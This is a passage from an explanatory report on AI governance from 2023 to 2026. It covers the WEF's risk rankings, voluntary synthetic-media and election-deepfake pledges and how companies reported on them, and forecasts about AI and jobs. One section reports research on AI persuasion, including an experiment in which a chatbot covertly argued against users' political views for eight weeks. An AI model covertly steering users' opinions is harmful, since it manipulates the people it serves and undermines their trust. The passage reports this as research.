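None of this evidence compares misinformation with war, floods or recession. The defenders showed that false beliefs can do serious harm, but the ranking implied that they would do more harm than 33 other risks. Very little evidence supports the ranking as an estimate of damage. It is defensible as a record of what the WEF's respondents feared in the autumn of 2023, and AI researchers surveyed that October also put false content first.

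The disagreement continues in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts. One participant doubted that all the money in the world could keep the cost of AI misinformation below $100 billion in five years. Another thought the extra harm "actually has a ceiling" because people already hear so much that is untrue.

### Who cited the ranking

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, cited the ranking within a week. According to UnHerd (2024), she told the Davos meeting on 16 January 2024 that disinformation and misinformation were the top concern of the "global business community" for the next two years, followed by polarisation. She wanted businesses and governments to work together on the problem.

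Von der Leyen's description was wrong. Just over half of the people behind the ranking did not work in business, and the 11,000 business leaders in the other survey had mostly named economic downturn. She also got the order slightly wrong, since extreme weather ranked between misinformation and polarisation. UnHerd wrongly wrote that misinformation had scored more than three times higher "in risk level" than the erosion of free speech. The figures behind this, 53% and 16%, are the shares of people who chose each option on the crisis question, and do not measure how severe anyone thought the risks were.

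Von der Leyen's speech passes two of the five tests of influence. It came after the ranking, and the route is clear because she cited the WEF's findings at the WEF's own meeting. It fails the test of movement because the European Union had already adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022. That law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation, so the ranking gave the Commission a new argument for an existing policy. No legislature is known to have changed its position because of the ranking.

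Researchers and campaigners used the ranking more freely. Lewandowsky's *Truth and democracy in an era of misinformation* (2024), published in the journal Science, cited it as evidence that concern is widespread, which is what the survey measured. The head of the European Broadcasting Union, which represents public broadcasters, went further in the World Economic Forum's *EBU chief* (2025). He used the next year's ranking to argue that defending facts was urgent, and said of the threats, "They are here now." Zurich North America's *The rising risk of misinformation and disinformation* (2024) advised companies to have a plan for reducing the risk. One of its examples was a chatbot that gets facts wrong when summarising a text, which is a product fault that has little to do with elections.

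By November 2026 the idea was being repeated without the WEF's name. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a review of laws on misinformation, opens by stating that harmful information is a recognised top risk, comparable to climate change and armed conflict. A ranking of perceptions can become accepted as fact in this way, as happened with the WEF's competitiveness rankings.

### The 2025 and 2026 editions

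In the 2025 edition, misinformation again ranked first among risks for the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and armed conflict. The survey was smaller, with just over 900 respondents, according to IISD's *Environmental risks dominate ten year horizon*. Among risks for the next ten years, misinformation again ranked fifth and adverse outcomes of AI sixth.

In January 2026, misinformation fell to second in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*. "Geoeconomic confrontation", meaning the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against rivals, rose eight places to first after a year of trade disputes. Respondents may have been as worried about misinformation as before, but more worried about trade conflict. Younger respondents still ranked misinformation above geoeconomic confrontation.

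In the ten-year ranking, misinformation rose to fourth and adverse outcomes of AI to fifth. In the two-year ranking, adverse outcomes of AI came 30th, one place lower than in 2024, despite two years of rapid progress in AI. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents either see these dangers as still distant or count them as part of nearer ones, such as war and misinformation. The survey results don't show which explanation is correct. The second is plausible because the items overlap, and if it is correct, 30th place understates the concern about AI.

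Two other results can't be read as trends because the survey changed between 2024 and 2026. In 2024, 53% of respondents chose AI-generated misinformation as a likely crisis for the year, but they could pick up to five risks. In 2026, 7% chose misinformation as the top risk for the year, when they could name only one and the item no longer specified AI. The WEF also changed the items on work. Unemployment was a separate item in 2024 and ranked 30th. By 2026 the WEF had combined it with lack of economic opportunity, and the new item ranked 13th. Much or all of that 17-place rise may come from the new wording rather than greater concern about jobs.

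## The election accord and synthetic media pledges, 2023 to 2026

By the time the World Economic Forum's survey ranked misinformation first in January 2024, some companies had already spent years writing rules for AI-generated fakes. They did much of this work at the Partnership on AI, alongside newsrooms and human rights groups. The main result was *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, a voluntary framework for images, sound and video generated or altered, usually with AI. The Partnership published it on 27 February 2023, a month before the pause letter and two months before the WEF's first summit on generative AI.

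### Rules for toolmakers, creators and distributors

Of the framework's 20 recommendations, three apply to everyone, six to companies that build the tools, two to people who create synthetic media and nine to those who distribute it. Under the framework, toolmakers should explain the risks of their products, publish rules for using them and build in ways to disclose that content is synthetic. Creators should also disclose that their content is synthetic, especially when not knowing would change how an audience sees it, and explain how they got consent from the people they depict. Social media platforms should look for harmful fakes and then label them, show them to fewer people or remove them.

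The framework distinguishes two kinds of disclosure. Direct disclosure is something the audience can see or hear, such as a caption. Indirect disclosure is a signal in the file that software can read, such as an invisible watermark or signed metadata recording where the file came from. A platform that finds the signal can add a visible label. The Partnership described making such signals durable as an open research problem.

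The framework focuses on sound and pictures, not text. The Partnership on AI did not audit or certify anyone, and supporters only had to join its discussions and submit one case study a year. Its *Industry Leaders Launch Framework for Responsible Use of AI-Generated Media* lists ten launch partners: Adobe, OpenAI, TikTok, the dating app Bumble, the broadcasters BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada, the human rights group WITNESS and three synthetic media start-ups.

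All ten contributed a case study to the Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024), and the Partnership wrote an eleventh on elections. The BBC used AI to disguise the faces of people in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous, with a spoken notice at the start and a caption whenever a disguised face appeared. CBC, the other broadcaster, considered using AI to hide a source's identity but decided against it, partly because its audience was not familiar enough with the technique.

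TikTok and Bumble have to spot fakes made with other companies' tools, and both wanted toolmakers to mark their output. The Partnership made this one of seven best practices. The advice is sensible, but it moves some of the work from distributors to toolmakers, so the companies that asked for it stood to benefit.

The Partnership acknowledged the criticism that technology companies promote voluntary rules to "stave off government regulation", and added, "This is often true." Its remedy was the yearly case study, which outsiders could use to hold a company to account. But each organisation chose its own subject and how much detail to give, so the case studies illustrate particular decisions and cannot show how a company usually behaves.

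### How voluntary rules reach officials

*Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) uses 23 interviews to study how this kind of work reaches policy. Thirteen were with people from companies, newsrooms and charities that had taken part in the framework or in an earlier Partnership project on detecting deepfakes. The other ten were with policymakers in Europe and North America who had taken part in neither. The study probably leans towards a favourable view, because Leibowicz works at the Partnership and led both projects, and the participants had chosen to spend time on voluntary rules, though the interviews with policymakers are a partial check on this.

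Interviewees thought that voluntary work mattered most when it was ready before officials began drafting. A body like the Partnership can agree on norms and test them faster than a legislature can act, and officials can then borrow what worked. In an interview for the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Can AI be developed and used responsibly?*, the Partnership's representative said that the framework did not replace regulation but that "we wanted to get ahead of that work".

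Several interviewees doubted that voluntary rules achieved anything by themselves. One policymaker called such commitments "all bogus" and said companies love a voluntary standard because nobody enforces it. An industry participant who had worked on them said they were "not effective at motivating action of any kind". If these critics are right, a voluntary text matters mainly as a draft for a later law. Leibowicz does not trace a clause in any law back to the Partnership, so the interviews make this kind of influence plausible but do not document a specific case.

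The interviews also cast doubt on labels as a remedy. Most interviewees supported labels but thought that "AI or not" was the wrong question. Nearly all photographs may soon involve some AI, if only to correct the colours, and a genuine video with a false caption can mislead viewers without any AI. Viewers need to know whether content misrepresents something, which a watermark cannot show.

### What the companies promised in Munich

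On 16 February 2024, five weeks after the WEF published its ranking, 20 technology companies announced an accord on AI-generated election deepfakes at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. More than 50 countries were due to hold national elections that year. In January, automated calls imitating President Biden's voice had discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) lists Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X among the signatories, but not the popular image generator Midjourney.

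The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake what candidates, election officials and similar figures look like, say or do, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. It excludes written text, research models and products mainly for businesses. The companies made eight commitments, which ran only "through 2024".

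| Commitment | What the wording left open |
|---|---|
| 1. Develop technology such as watermarks and signed metadata | Companies work "toward" marking realistic content, "as appropriate" |
| 2. Assess their own models for election risks | No method, and no duty to publish the results |
| 3. Seek to detect deceptive election content on their platforms | Each company chooses its own means |
| 4. Seek to address what they detect | No duty to remove or label it |
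| 5. Share good practice with one another | Companies need only explore ways to share tools and signals |
| 6. Tell the public how they deal with such content | No list of figures to publish |
| 7. Continue to engage with civil society and academics | Through existing channels, with no say over the accord |
| 8. Support public education | Any of several activities would count |

Nick Clegg of Meta told O'Brien and Swenson that the accord did not try to impose "a straitjacket on everybody". The loose wording probably helped attract companies with very different policies. X was the most surprising signatory, because its owner, Elon Musk, had sharply cut its content moderation teams.

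The accord set no common measures of progress and did not provide for an outside audit, and civil society groups were not parties to it. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable". Lisa Gilbert of Public Citizen, a US consumer group, took a similar view in the statement *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI*. She welcomed the companies' promise to police themselves but wanted them to hold back risky tools, especially those that turn text into video, until they had adequate safeguards.

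Officials welcomed the accord but did not treat it as a replacement for law. Věra Jourová of the European Commission said the Commission would support voluntary action and "insist on full compliance with all the laws", according to the Munich Security Conference's *The launch of the AI Elections Accord* (2024). Seven more companies signed later. The Munich Security Conference lists 27 signatories, including LinkedIn and GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

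### A year of self-reporting

The fullest check on the accord is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), published a year after the signing. The signatories had three chances to report what they had done. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024, progress updates appeared on the accord's website in September, and the Brennan Center sent its own request in December, which twelve companies answered.

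85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but each of the other two requests got responses from fewer than half. On average, companies addressed 66.4% of the eight commitments across the three occasions. This figure probably covers only the reports that companies sent. If missing reports had counted as zero, the average could not have exceeded about 62%, even if every report sent had addressed all eight commitments.

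The reports varied in both number and quality. Google told Warner about information panels on elections and 25 million euros for media literacy. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not describe any specific action. Only six companies responded on all three occasions: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) took every claim at face value, according to an appendix. A company could therefore earn a good rating by describing its work well, while one that did a great deal but reported nothing was rated "not met or no information provided". Missing reports accounted for 65.5% of those ratings. The assessment is good evidence of how openly companies reported but weak evidence of what they did. Wang and colleagues' scores for the White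 House commitments, which rest on public evidence, have the same weakness.

The Partnership on AI did better on reporting than the accord. All ten of its launch partners delivered their first case. They had agreed when they joined to report every year, and one organisation was responsible for collecting the reports. The accord had neither arrangement. The comparison is rough, because ten volunteers who had already worked with the Partnership were more likely to cooperate than 27 companies that signed a short public text.

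### What AI fakes did in the 2024 elections

The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the outcome of any major election in 2024, though it thought AI was eroding the quality of public information. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that the deceptive ones would have cost little to make without AI.

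There were still real incidents. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve*, written just before the 2025 conference, mentions deepfake videos of politicians endorsing their opponents, hundreds of unreliable AI-generated news sites, and disputes over whether recordings were genuine. US intelligence agencies found that Russia and Iran had used generative AI to try to interfere in the American election. Romania's Constitutional Court cited extensive use of AI when it annulled a presidential election, although it was responding to evidence of a wider Russian campaign.

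None of this shows that the accord worked. Fakes may have had little effect because companies blocked the worst of them, because voters were hard to fool, or because few people tried. Midjourney and many makers of freely available models had not signed, so anyone determined to produce a fake could have used their tools instead. To judge the accord's effect, a researcher would need records of what the companies detected and refused, but the accord did not require them to publish any.

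### Persuasion without fakes

The evidence that AI can change political opinions has become much stronger since 2024, but it concerns conversation rather than fake pictures. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

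Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing, shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group. AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more. The models also outperformed professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary people by 8.2. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to AI gave 21 pence more, and those who had talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

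AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model to short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how far opinions moved. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could barely tell when their partner had made things up. However, among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

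In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven large language models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

But in these experiments the researchers made sure that participants received a persuasive message. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

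The hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The open conversation shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while the hidden campaign shifted it by 1 point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The subject never came up for four in ten users in the hidden campaign, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about economics, and those who did see it changed their minds only slightly. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

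Elections come up even less often than money and work. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found 0.51% of US conversations with its model Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. Their experiment does not rule out a larger effect, because they deliberately gave the chatbot restrained instructions and a company could train a more persuasive model. But they chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily, so effects would probably be smaller in a heated election.

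The two pledges concentrate on sound and pictures. A chatbot that makes a misleading written case for a candidate does not produce "Deceptive AI Election Content" as the companies defined it. Labels may not help much with written messages either. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which telling people that AI had written a policy message did not make it less persuasive, even though most of them believed the label. The companies framed the problem as one of fake recordings, and so chose the part that watermarks and metadata could address.

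### Did the pledges shape the law?

Both pledges include labels and watermarks, so labelling laws are a natural place to look for their influence. The best-known example, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it. It also requires those who use such systems to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, with a lighter duty for art and satire. These duties resemble the Partnership's indirect and direct disclosure, respectively.

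| Test | Partnership's framework, February 2023 | Election accord, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the final text, but after the first draft of April 2021 | Two weeks after EU governments endorsed the final text |
| Match of wording | Similar ideas, in common technical terms | "Technically feasible" appears in both, but the law had it first |
| Absence of an earlier source | Fails: the 2021 draft already required disclosure of deepfakes | Fails for the same reason |
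| A traceable route | Contact with policymakers in general, none traced to this article | None known |
| Movement | The EU added the marking duty in 2023, when many others were calling for watermarks | None |

The accord cannot have shaped Article 50, and the companies may instead have written their pledge with the coming law in mind. The Partnership's framework is a more plausible influence, but only on the marking duty, which could also have come from other sources. China's rules requiring labels on synthetic content took effect in January 2023, and the pause letter called for watermarks that March. Article 50 also covers text, which both pledges largely left out, so legislators did not simply adopt the companies' view of the problem.

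Texas and California had already passed laws on election deepfakes in 2019. Days before the companies signed the accord, the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that AI-generated voices in automated calls were illegal. The accord did not commit its signatories to support such laws. X, a signatory, sued California over a 2024 law that required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content, and a federal judge struck the law down in August 2025.

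The pledges may have had more effect by easing pressure for a federal law, as the Partnership's comment about staving off regulation suggests. Congress had not regulated AI in politics when the companies signed. Two years later, Warner (2026) still counted the accord, an industry standard for provenance and a "patchwork of state laws" among the few meaningful protections against manipulated media. This is consistent with the pledges having eased that pressure but does not confirm it. Congress had other reasons not to act, including disagreements over free speech, and no published draft or testimony shows that legislators held back because of the accord.

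### Requests before the 2026 midterms

The accord's commitments expired at the end of 2024. Just Security urged the companies to replace them with lasting commitments, including regular staffing, data for independent researchers and figures on enforcement. In February 2025 the Munich Security Conference helped organise a roundtable on the accord's future for 25 people from companies, government, universities and civil society.

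The requests became more specific as the US midterm elections of November 2026 approached. On 16 March, Warner wrote to technology companies, including Adobe, Anthropic, Bluesky and Canva. He asked toolmakers to attach provenance data and visible watermarks to everything their products generate, and to set up channels for journalists to check suspicious content quickly. He asked platforms to screen uploads for those signals and keep a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules. Warner wanted the companies to commit publicly to these measures, but he did not ask them to renew the accord.

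On 17 June, 24 civil society groups urged companies in a letter, Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord for future elections and to publish what they did about it. The groups wrote that several platforms had cut back their election programmes over the previous year and a half and now relied on notes from users instead of professional fact-checkers. The groups had not been parties to the accord in 2024, but they described it as an important starting place.

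OpenAI and Anthropic each published election policies that year, though neither is known to have meant them as a reply to the letters. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* describes provenance tools as useful but incomplete. In it, the company offers to work with social media platforms on using these tools and supports a Senate bill that would ban people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. The ban would mainly apply to people who spread such content rather than to the companies whose tools produced it.

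In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, Anthropic argues that models can help democracy if they answer questions about parties, candidates and voting accurately and impartially. In their June letter, however, the civil society groups asked that chatbots not answer any questions about when, where and how to vote, and instead send people to election offices or trusted nonpartisan sources.

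## Jobs as a matter of retraining, 2023 to 2026

Business-led forums expected toolmakers and platforms to manage deceptive content, but they treated job losses mainly as a shortage of skills. Their remedies therefore relied more on workers, schools and training budgets than on the companies selling or buying AI. On 1 May 2023, about six weeks before its Presidio Recommendations, the WEF published a large survey of employers.

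### What large employers expected

The World Economic Forum surveys large employers every two years or so about the jobs they expect to add and cut. *Future of Jobs Report 2023* drew on 803 companies, and *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* drew on 1,043. The press release for the 2025 edition, reproduced in Eco-Business' *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, also gives the job totals.

| | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
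|---|---|---|
| People the surveyed companies employ | 11.3 million | 14.1 million |
| Period | 2023 to 2027 | 2025 to 2030 |
| Employees the totals cover | 673 million | 1.18 billion |
| Jobs created | 69 million | 170 million |
| Jobs lost | 83 million | 92 million |
| Net change | Loss of 14 million (2%) | Gain of 78 million (7%) |
| Expectations about AI | 50% of companies expected it to create jobs, 25% to cut them | 41% expected to cut staff as AI became able to do their work |

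The swing from a net loss to a net gain is weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. The totals include jobs that employers expect to gain or lose because of ageing populations, green investment, inflation and trade disputes. In the 2025 edition, the WEF attributed 11 million new jobs and 9 million lost ones to AI and information processing. The two editions also cover different countries and very different numbers of employees.

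The finding that 41% of employers planned to cut staff by 2030 attracted the most attention. The figure is a share of employers, not jobs, so a company planning to cut ten posts counts as much as one planning to cut ten thousand. In the same survey, 77% of employers planned to train existing staff to work with AI, so at least 18% must have planned to do both. CNN's *41% of companies worldwide plan to reduce workforces by 2030* (2025) noted that the WEF no longer claimed, as it had in the previous edition, that most technologies would be a net positive for jobs.

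### From a thousand companies to 170 million jobs

The global totals start as individual executives' estimates for their own companies, though they look like forecasts of the labour market. The WEF produced the totals in the 2025 edition in four steps.

1. An executive names up to five roles in each of four groups: growing, declining, stable, and small but important and growing.
2. The executive estimates what share of the workforce each group makes up and how much the growing and declining groups will change by 2030.
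3. The WEF averages the answers for each role across all the companies that named it.
4. The WEF multiplies the result by the number of employees worldwide who do that kind of work, according to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work.

If the surveyed companies expected to employ 20% fewer clerks of one kind, and the ILO counted 40 million such clerks, the WEF would report 8 million fewer jobs, even if the companies employed only a few hundred thousand of those clerks. The surveyed companies employ just over 1% of the 1.18 billion people in the totals. The WEF aimed the survey at companies with at least 500 staff and left out small firms and informal work. It had no occupational figures for China, so it assumed that China's mix of jobs matched the world's.

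Even a survey with a perfect sample of large companies would measure intentions rather than outcomes. Executives cannot report the jobs that companies not yet founded will create, or foresee the job losses a rival will cause. Their plans also change with interest rates and sales. Executives may also prefer to announce training rather than redundancies, and a plan to train people does not commit them to a particular number.

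Employers' answers to the survey can be far from what happens. In 2020, they expected machines to do 47% of work tasks by 2025. By the 2023 edition, the share had risen by only one percentage point in three years, to 34%, and employers had lowered their forecast to 42% by 2027. Most of that period came before generative AI was widely available, so employers could underestimate the pace of automation next time.

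The survey is better evidence of what large employers want from governments. In the 2025 edition, the World Economic Forum asked which public policies would do most to improve access to talent. Funding for retraining came first with 55%, followed by provision of retraining with 52% and better public education with 47%. Flexibility in hiring and firing came fourth with 44%, and wage subsidies fell to eighth with 26%.

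That question framed the problem as a shortage of suitable workers, so employers had no reason to mention unemployment benefits or giving staff a say in how a company uses AI. Workers had different priorities. When the payroll company ADP asked them, for the same report, what would make them stay in a job, they ranked working hours first and training seventh.

### How the WEF scored jobs for exposure to language models

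In September 2023 the World Economic Forum and Accenture tried a method that did not depend on employers' opinions. The Forum's *Jobs of Tomorrow* (2023) divided 867 occupations from a US government database into 19,265 tasks and assessed each task with four yes-or-no questions.

- Does it depend on language, including mathematics and computer code?
- Does it need people to interact in real time?
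- Is it non-routine or poorly defined?
- Do law, ethics or social convention require a human?

People and GPT-4 each answered the questions once. If both judged that a task did not depend on language, the researchers set it aside. For every other task, they counted the "yes" answers from both to the last three questions, for a total from 0 to 6.

| Total | Category | What the WEF expected |
|---|---|---|
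| 0 | High potential for automation | A language model does the task instead of a person |
| 1 or 2 | High potential for augmentation | A person does the task more productively with a model |
| 3 to 6 | Low potential for either | A person does the task much as before |

Credit authorisers, checkers and clerks had the highest potential for automation, at 81% of their working time. Insurance underwriters had the highest potential for augmentation, at 100%.

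A single answer could move a task between the first two categories. If GPT-4 alone judged that convention required a human to check a loan applicant's records, and every other answer was "no", the task moved from the category where AI replaces a worker to the one where it helps a worker. When people and GPT-4 still disagreed after further training of the model, the researchers chose the answer that implied less impact. They did this to be cautious, but it also made the results more reassuring.

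A bigger problem is the inference from augmentation to job growth. If each underwriter can handle twice as many policies, an insurer needs half as many underwriters unless it sells more insurance. The WEF suggested that generative AI "could fuel significant job growth" because employers in its 2023 survey expected to hire more people for many of the jobs that scored high on augmentation. But those employers may have wanted more data analysts for other reasons, so the overlap doesn't show that augmentation creates jobs.

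Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) had used people and GPT-4 together in this way before the WEF did. Their paper, *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated that about 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. Nine of the 13 main contributors to the WEF's paper worked at Accenture, which sells advice on reorganising workforces. Companies with a commercial interest in AI therefore supplied two of the early measures of its effect on work. That does not make the scores wrong, and the method is open enough for others to criticise.

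Besides proposing training, the WEF told policymakers that they would need to reimagine social safety nets and target them at the people most likely to be affected. Its press release on the paper listed better foresight, an adaptable workforce, help with job transitions and lifelong learning, but left out safety nets (World Economic Forum, 2023). Journalists and officials who read only the release would have missed the one remedy that pays people while they are out of work.

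### The consortium and its 95 million trainees

On 4 April 2024 nine companies launched the AI-Enabled ICT Workforce Consortium to study jobs in information and communication technology (ICT). Cisco led the group, which also included Accenture, Eightfold, Google, IBM, Indeed, Intel, Microsoft and SAP. According to IBM's *Leading Companies Launch Consortium to Address AI's Impact on the Technology Workforce* (2024), the consortium's advisers included two American union bodies, the AFL-CIO and the Communications Workers of America.

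The companies said their goals would benefit more than 95 million people over ten years. Fortune reported that this total came from training goals that many of the companies already had. Two of the largest predate ChatGPT. In October 2021, IBM promised to train 30 million people (IBM, 2021), and a year later Cisco promised to train 25 million (Cisco, 2022). Together these two goals make up more than half the total.

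| Company | Goal | Progress by the company's own count |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 25 million by 2032 | 11.9 million after three years; deadline since moved to 2030 |
| IBM | 30 million by 2030 | Over 7 million by September 2023 |
| Intel | 30 million by 2030 | None given in the consortium's announcements |
| Microsoft | 10 million by 2025 | 12.6 million by July 2024 |
| SAP | 2 million by 2025 | None given in the consortium's announcements |

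Cisco's *AI and the Workforce* (2024) reported that Microsoft passed its goal within four months of the consortium's launch, so most of that training must have happened earlier. Nobody outside the companies checks these counts. A person who takes a course from Cisco and another from IBM could be counted twice, and the consortium's announcements do not define how much training a person must complete to be counted. More importantly, none of the goals concerns whether trainees found work, kept it or earned more.

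The consortium's research also assessed how AI would change roles rather than how it would affect employment. Its first report, in July 2024, found that AI would bring high or moderate "transformation" to 92% of the 47 technology roles it examined. A role can change a great deal while the number of people doing it rises, falls or stays the same. The companies recommended training in AI literacy, data analytics and prompt engineering (writing good instructions for a model).

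According to Cisco's *AI Workforce Consortium Finds 78% of ICT Roles Now Include AI* (2025), the consortium used job advertisements from two members, Indeed and Cornerstone, for its second report. Advertisements show which skills employers ask for, but not whom they hire or dismiss. The companies repeated the goal of 95 million without giving a combined count of people trained so far.

By late November 2026 the consortium had twelve members and had raised its goal to 130 million, according to Cisco's *The AI Workforce Consortium*. Its list of advisers still included trade associations and education groups, but no longer included either union body. Neither side is known to have explained why.

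A company can set training goals and still cut jobs. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg in May 2023 that the company would slow or pause hiring for back-office roles that AI could take over, and that this might affect about 7,800 jobs over five years. This did not contradict IBM's promise to train 30 million people, because that promise did not cover the size of its own workforce.

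### What others put beside retraining

The ILO's *Generative AI and Jobs* (2023), published a month before the WEF's paper, also used GPT-4 to score tasks. Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond found that 5.5% of employment in high-income countries was exposed to automation by generative AI, compared with 0.4% in low-income countries, and that clerical work was by far the most exposed. Like the WEF, they expected AI to change more jobs than it destroyed. But they wanted workers to have a voice in how employers introduced AI, and called for adequate social protection as well as training.

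The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in January 2024 that AI would affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide and about 60% in advanced economies, roughly half of them for the worse. It recommended safety nets and retraining. In a paper on fiscal policy that June, IMF staff favoured more generous unemployment insurance and stronger taxes on income from capital, but advised against a special tax on AI because it could slow productivity. The consortium quoted the 40% figure in its first report, as *Almost all ICT staff will need to reskill* (2024) noted, but responded with training.

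Trade unions often started with a different concern, employers' use of AI to manage workers. In April 2024 Britain's Trades Union Congress published a draft bill that would require employers to consult workers before using AI for high-risk decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and would give workers a right to human review. Bargaining had already produced enforceable limits in Hollywood, where the Writers Guild of America won a contract in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months. Under the contract, studios cannot require writers to use AI and must tell them if any material they are given is AI-generated.

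Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. His suggested responses included a "token tax", which would take perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model and redistribute it. Sam Altman's 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, had proposed taxing large companies and land to fund payments to every adult.

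| Source | Retraining | Income support | Bargaining or consultation | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEF, Future of Jobs reports | Main remedy | "Social support" in 2023; wage subsidies low on employers' list in 2025 | Not proposed | Not proposed |
| WEF, language models paper | Yes | Yes, targeted safety nets | Not proposed | Not proposed |
| The consortium | Main remedy | Not proposed | Not proposed, though unions first advised it | Not proposed |
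| ILO, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a main proposal |
| IMF, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Not a main proposal | Yes on capital income, no on AI itself |
| Trades Union Congress bill | Not its subject | Not its subject | Main remedy | Not its subject |
| Amodei, 2025 | Yes | Through redistribution | Not proposed | Yes, on AI revenue |

The forums recommended retraining, as almost everyone did, but they recommended unusually little else. The WEF came closest to supporting bargaining rights in item 22 of its Presidio Recommendations, which called for workers' "active participation". Retraining suits companies because it leaves decisions about hiring, firing and technology with the employer, and governments pay for much of it. Several of the consortium's members also run retraining courses. Yet company heads could raise the idea of taxes on AI, as Amodei and Altman did when speaking for themselves.

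Retraining can work, though not reliably. A large randomised evaluation of the US Workforce Investment Act found that access to training under the Act did not raise earnings within 30 months. Programmes that select applicants carefully and prepare them for particular jobs have done much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz et al., 2022) reports earnings gains of 14% to 39% in the year after training. The number of people who have taken an online course does not show whether their training was of this more effective kind.

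### The evidence by 2026

The best American data come from ADP's payroll records, which cover millions of workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses these records up to June 2026 and finds no evidence of widespread job displacement. However, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with young people's employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

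The 19% is a fall in young people's employment in the exposed occupations relative to the less exposed ones. If employment of young people had grown by 10% in the less exposed occupations, a gap of that size would mean a fall of about 11% in the exposed ones. Employers did not necessarily dismiss young workers, since a company can also shrink its junior staff by hiring fewer people.

Critics disputed the finding as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, and many of the young people in exposed occupations worked for them. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. These studies make the pattern more credible, but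 the 2022 start weakens the case that AI caused it, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap had widened since their first version, which is hard to explain by a single shock in 2022.

France shows a similar pattern. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) had concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (June 2026) that nobody could yet determine AI's total effect on employment. It also warned that some employers blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons.

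In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, a Head Topics report of November 2026. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a generally weak job market for young workers. This does not refute the American result, because AI could have reduced hiring further during a general decline, but it shows why researchers need to compare exposed jobs with less exposed ones.

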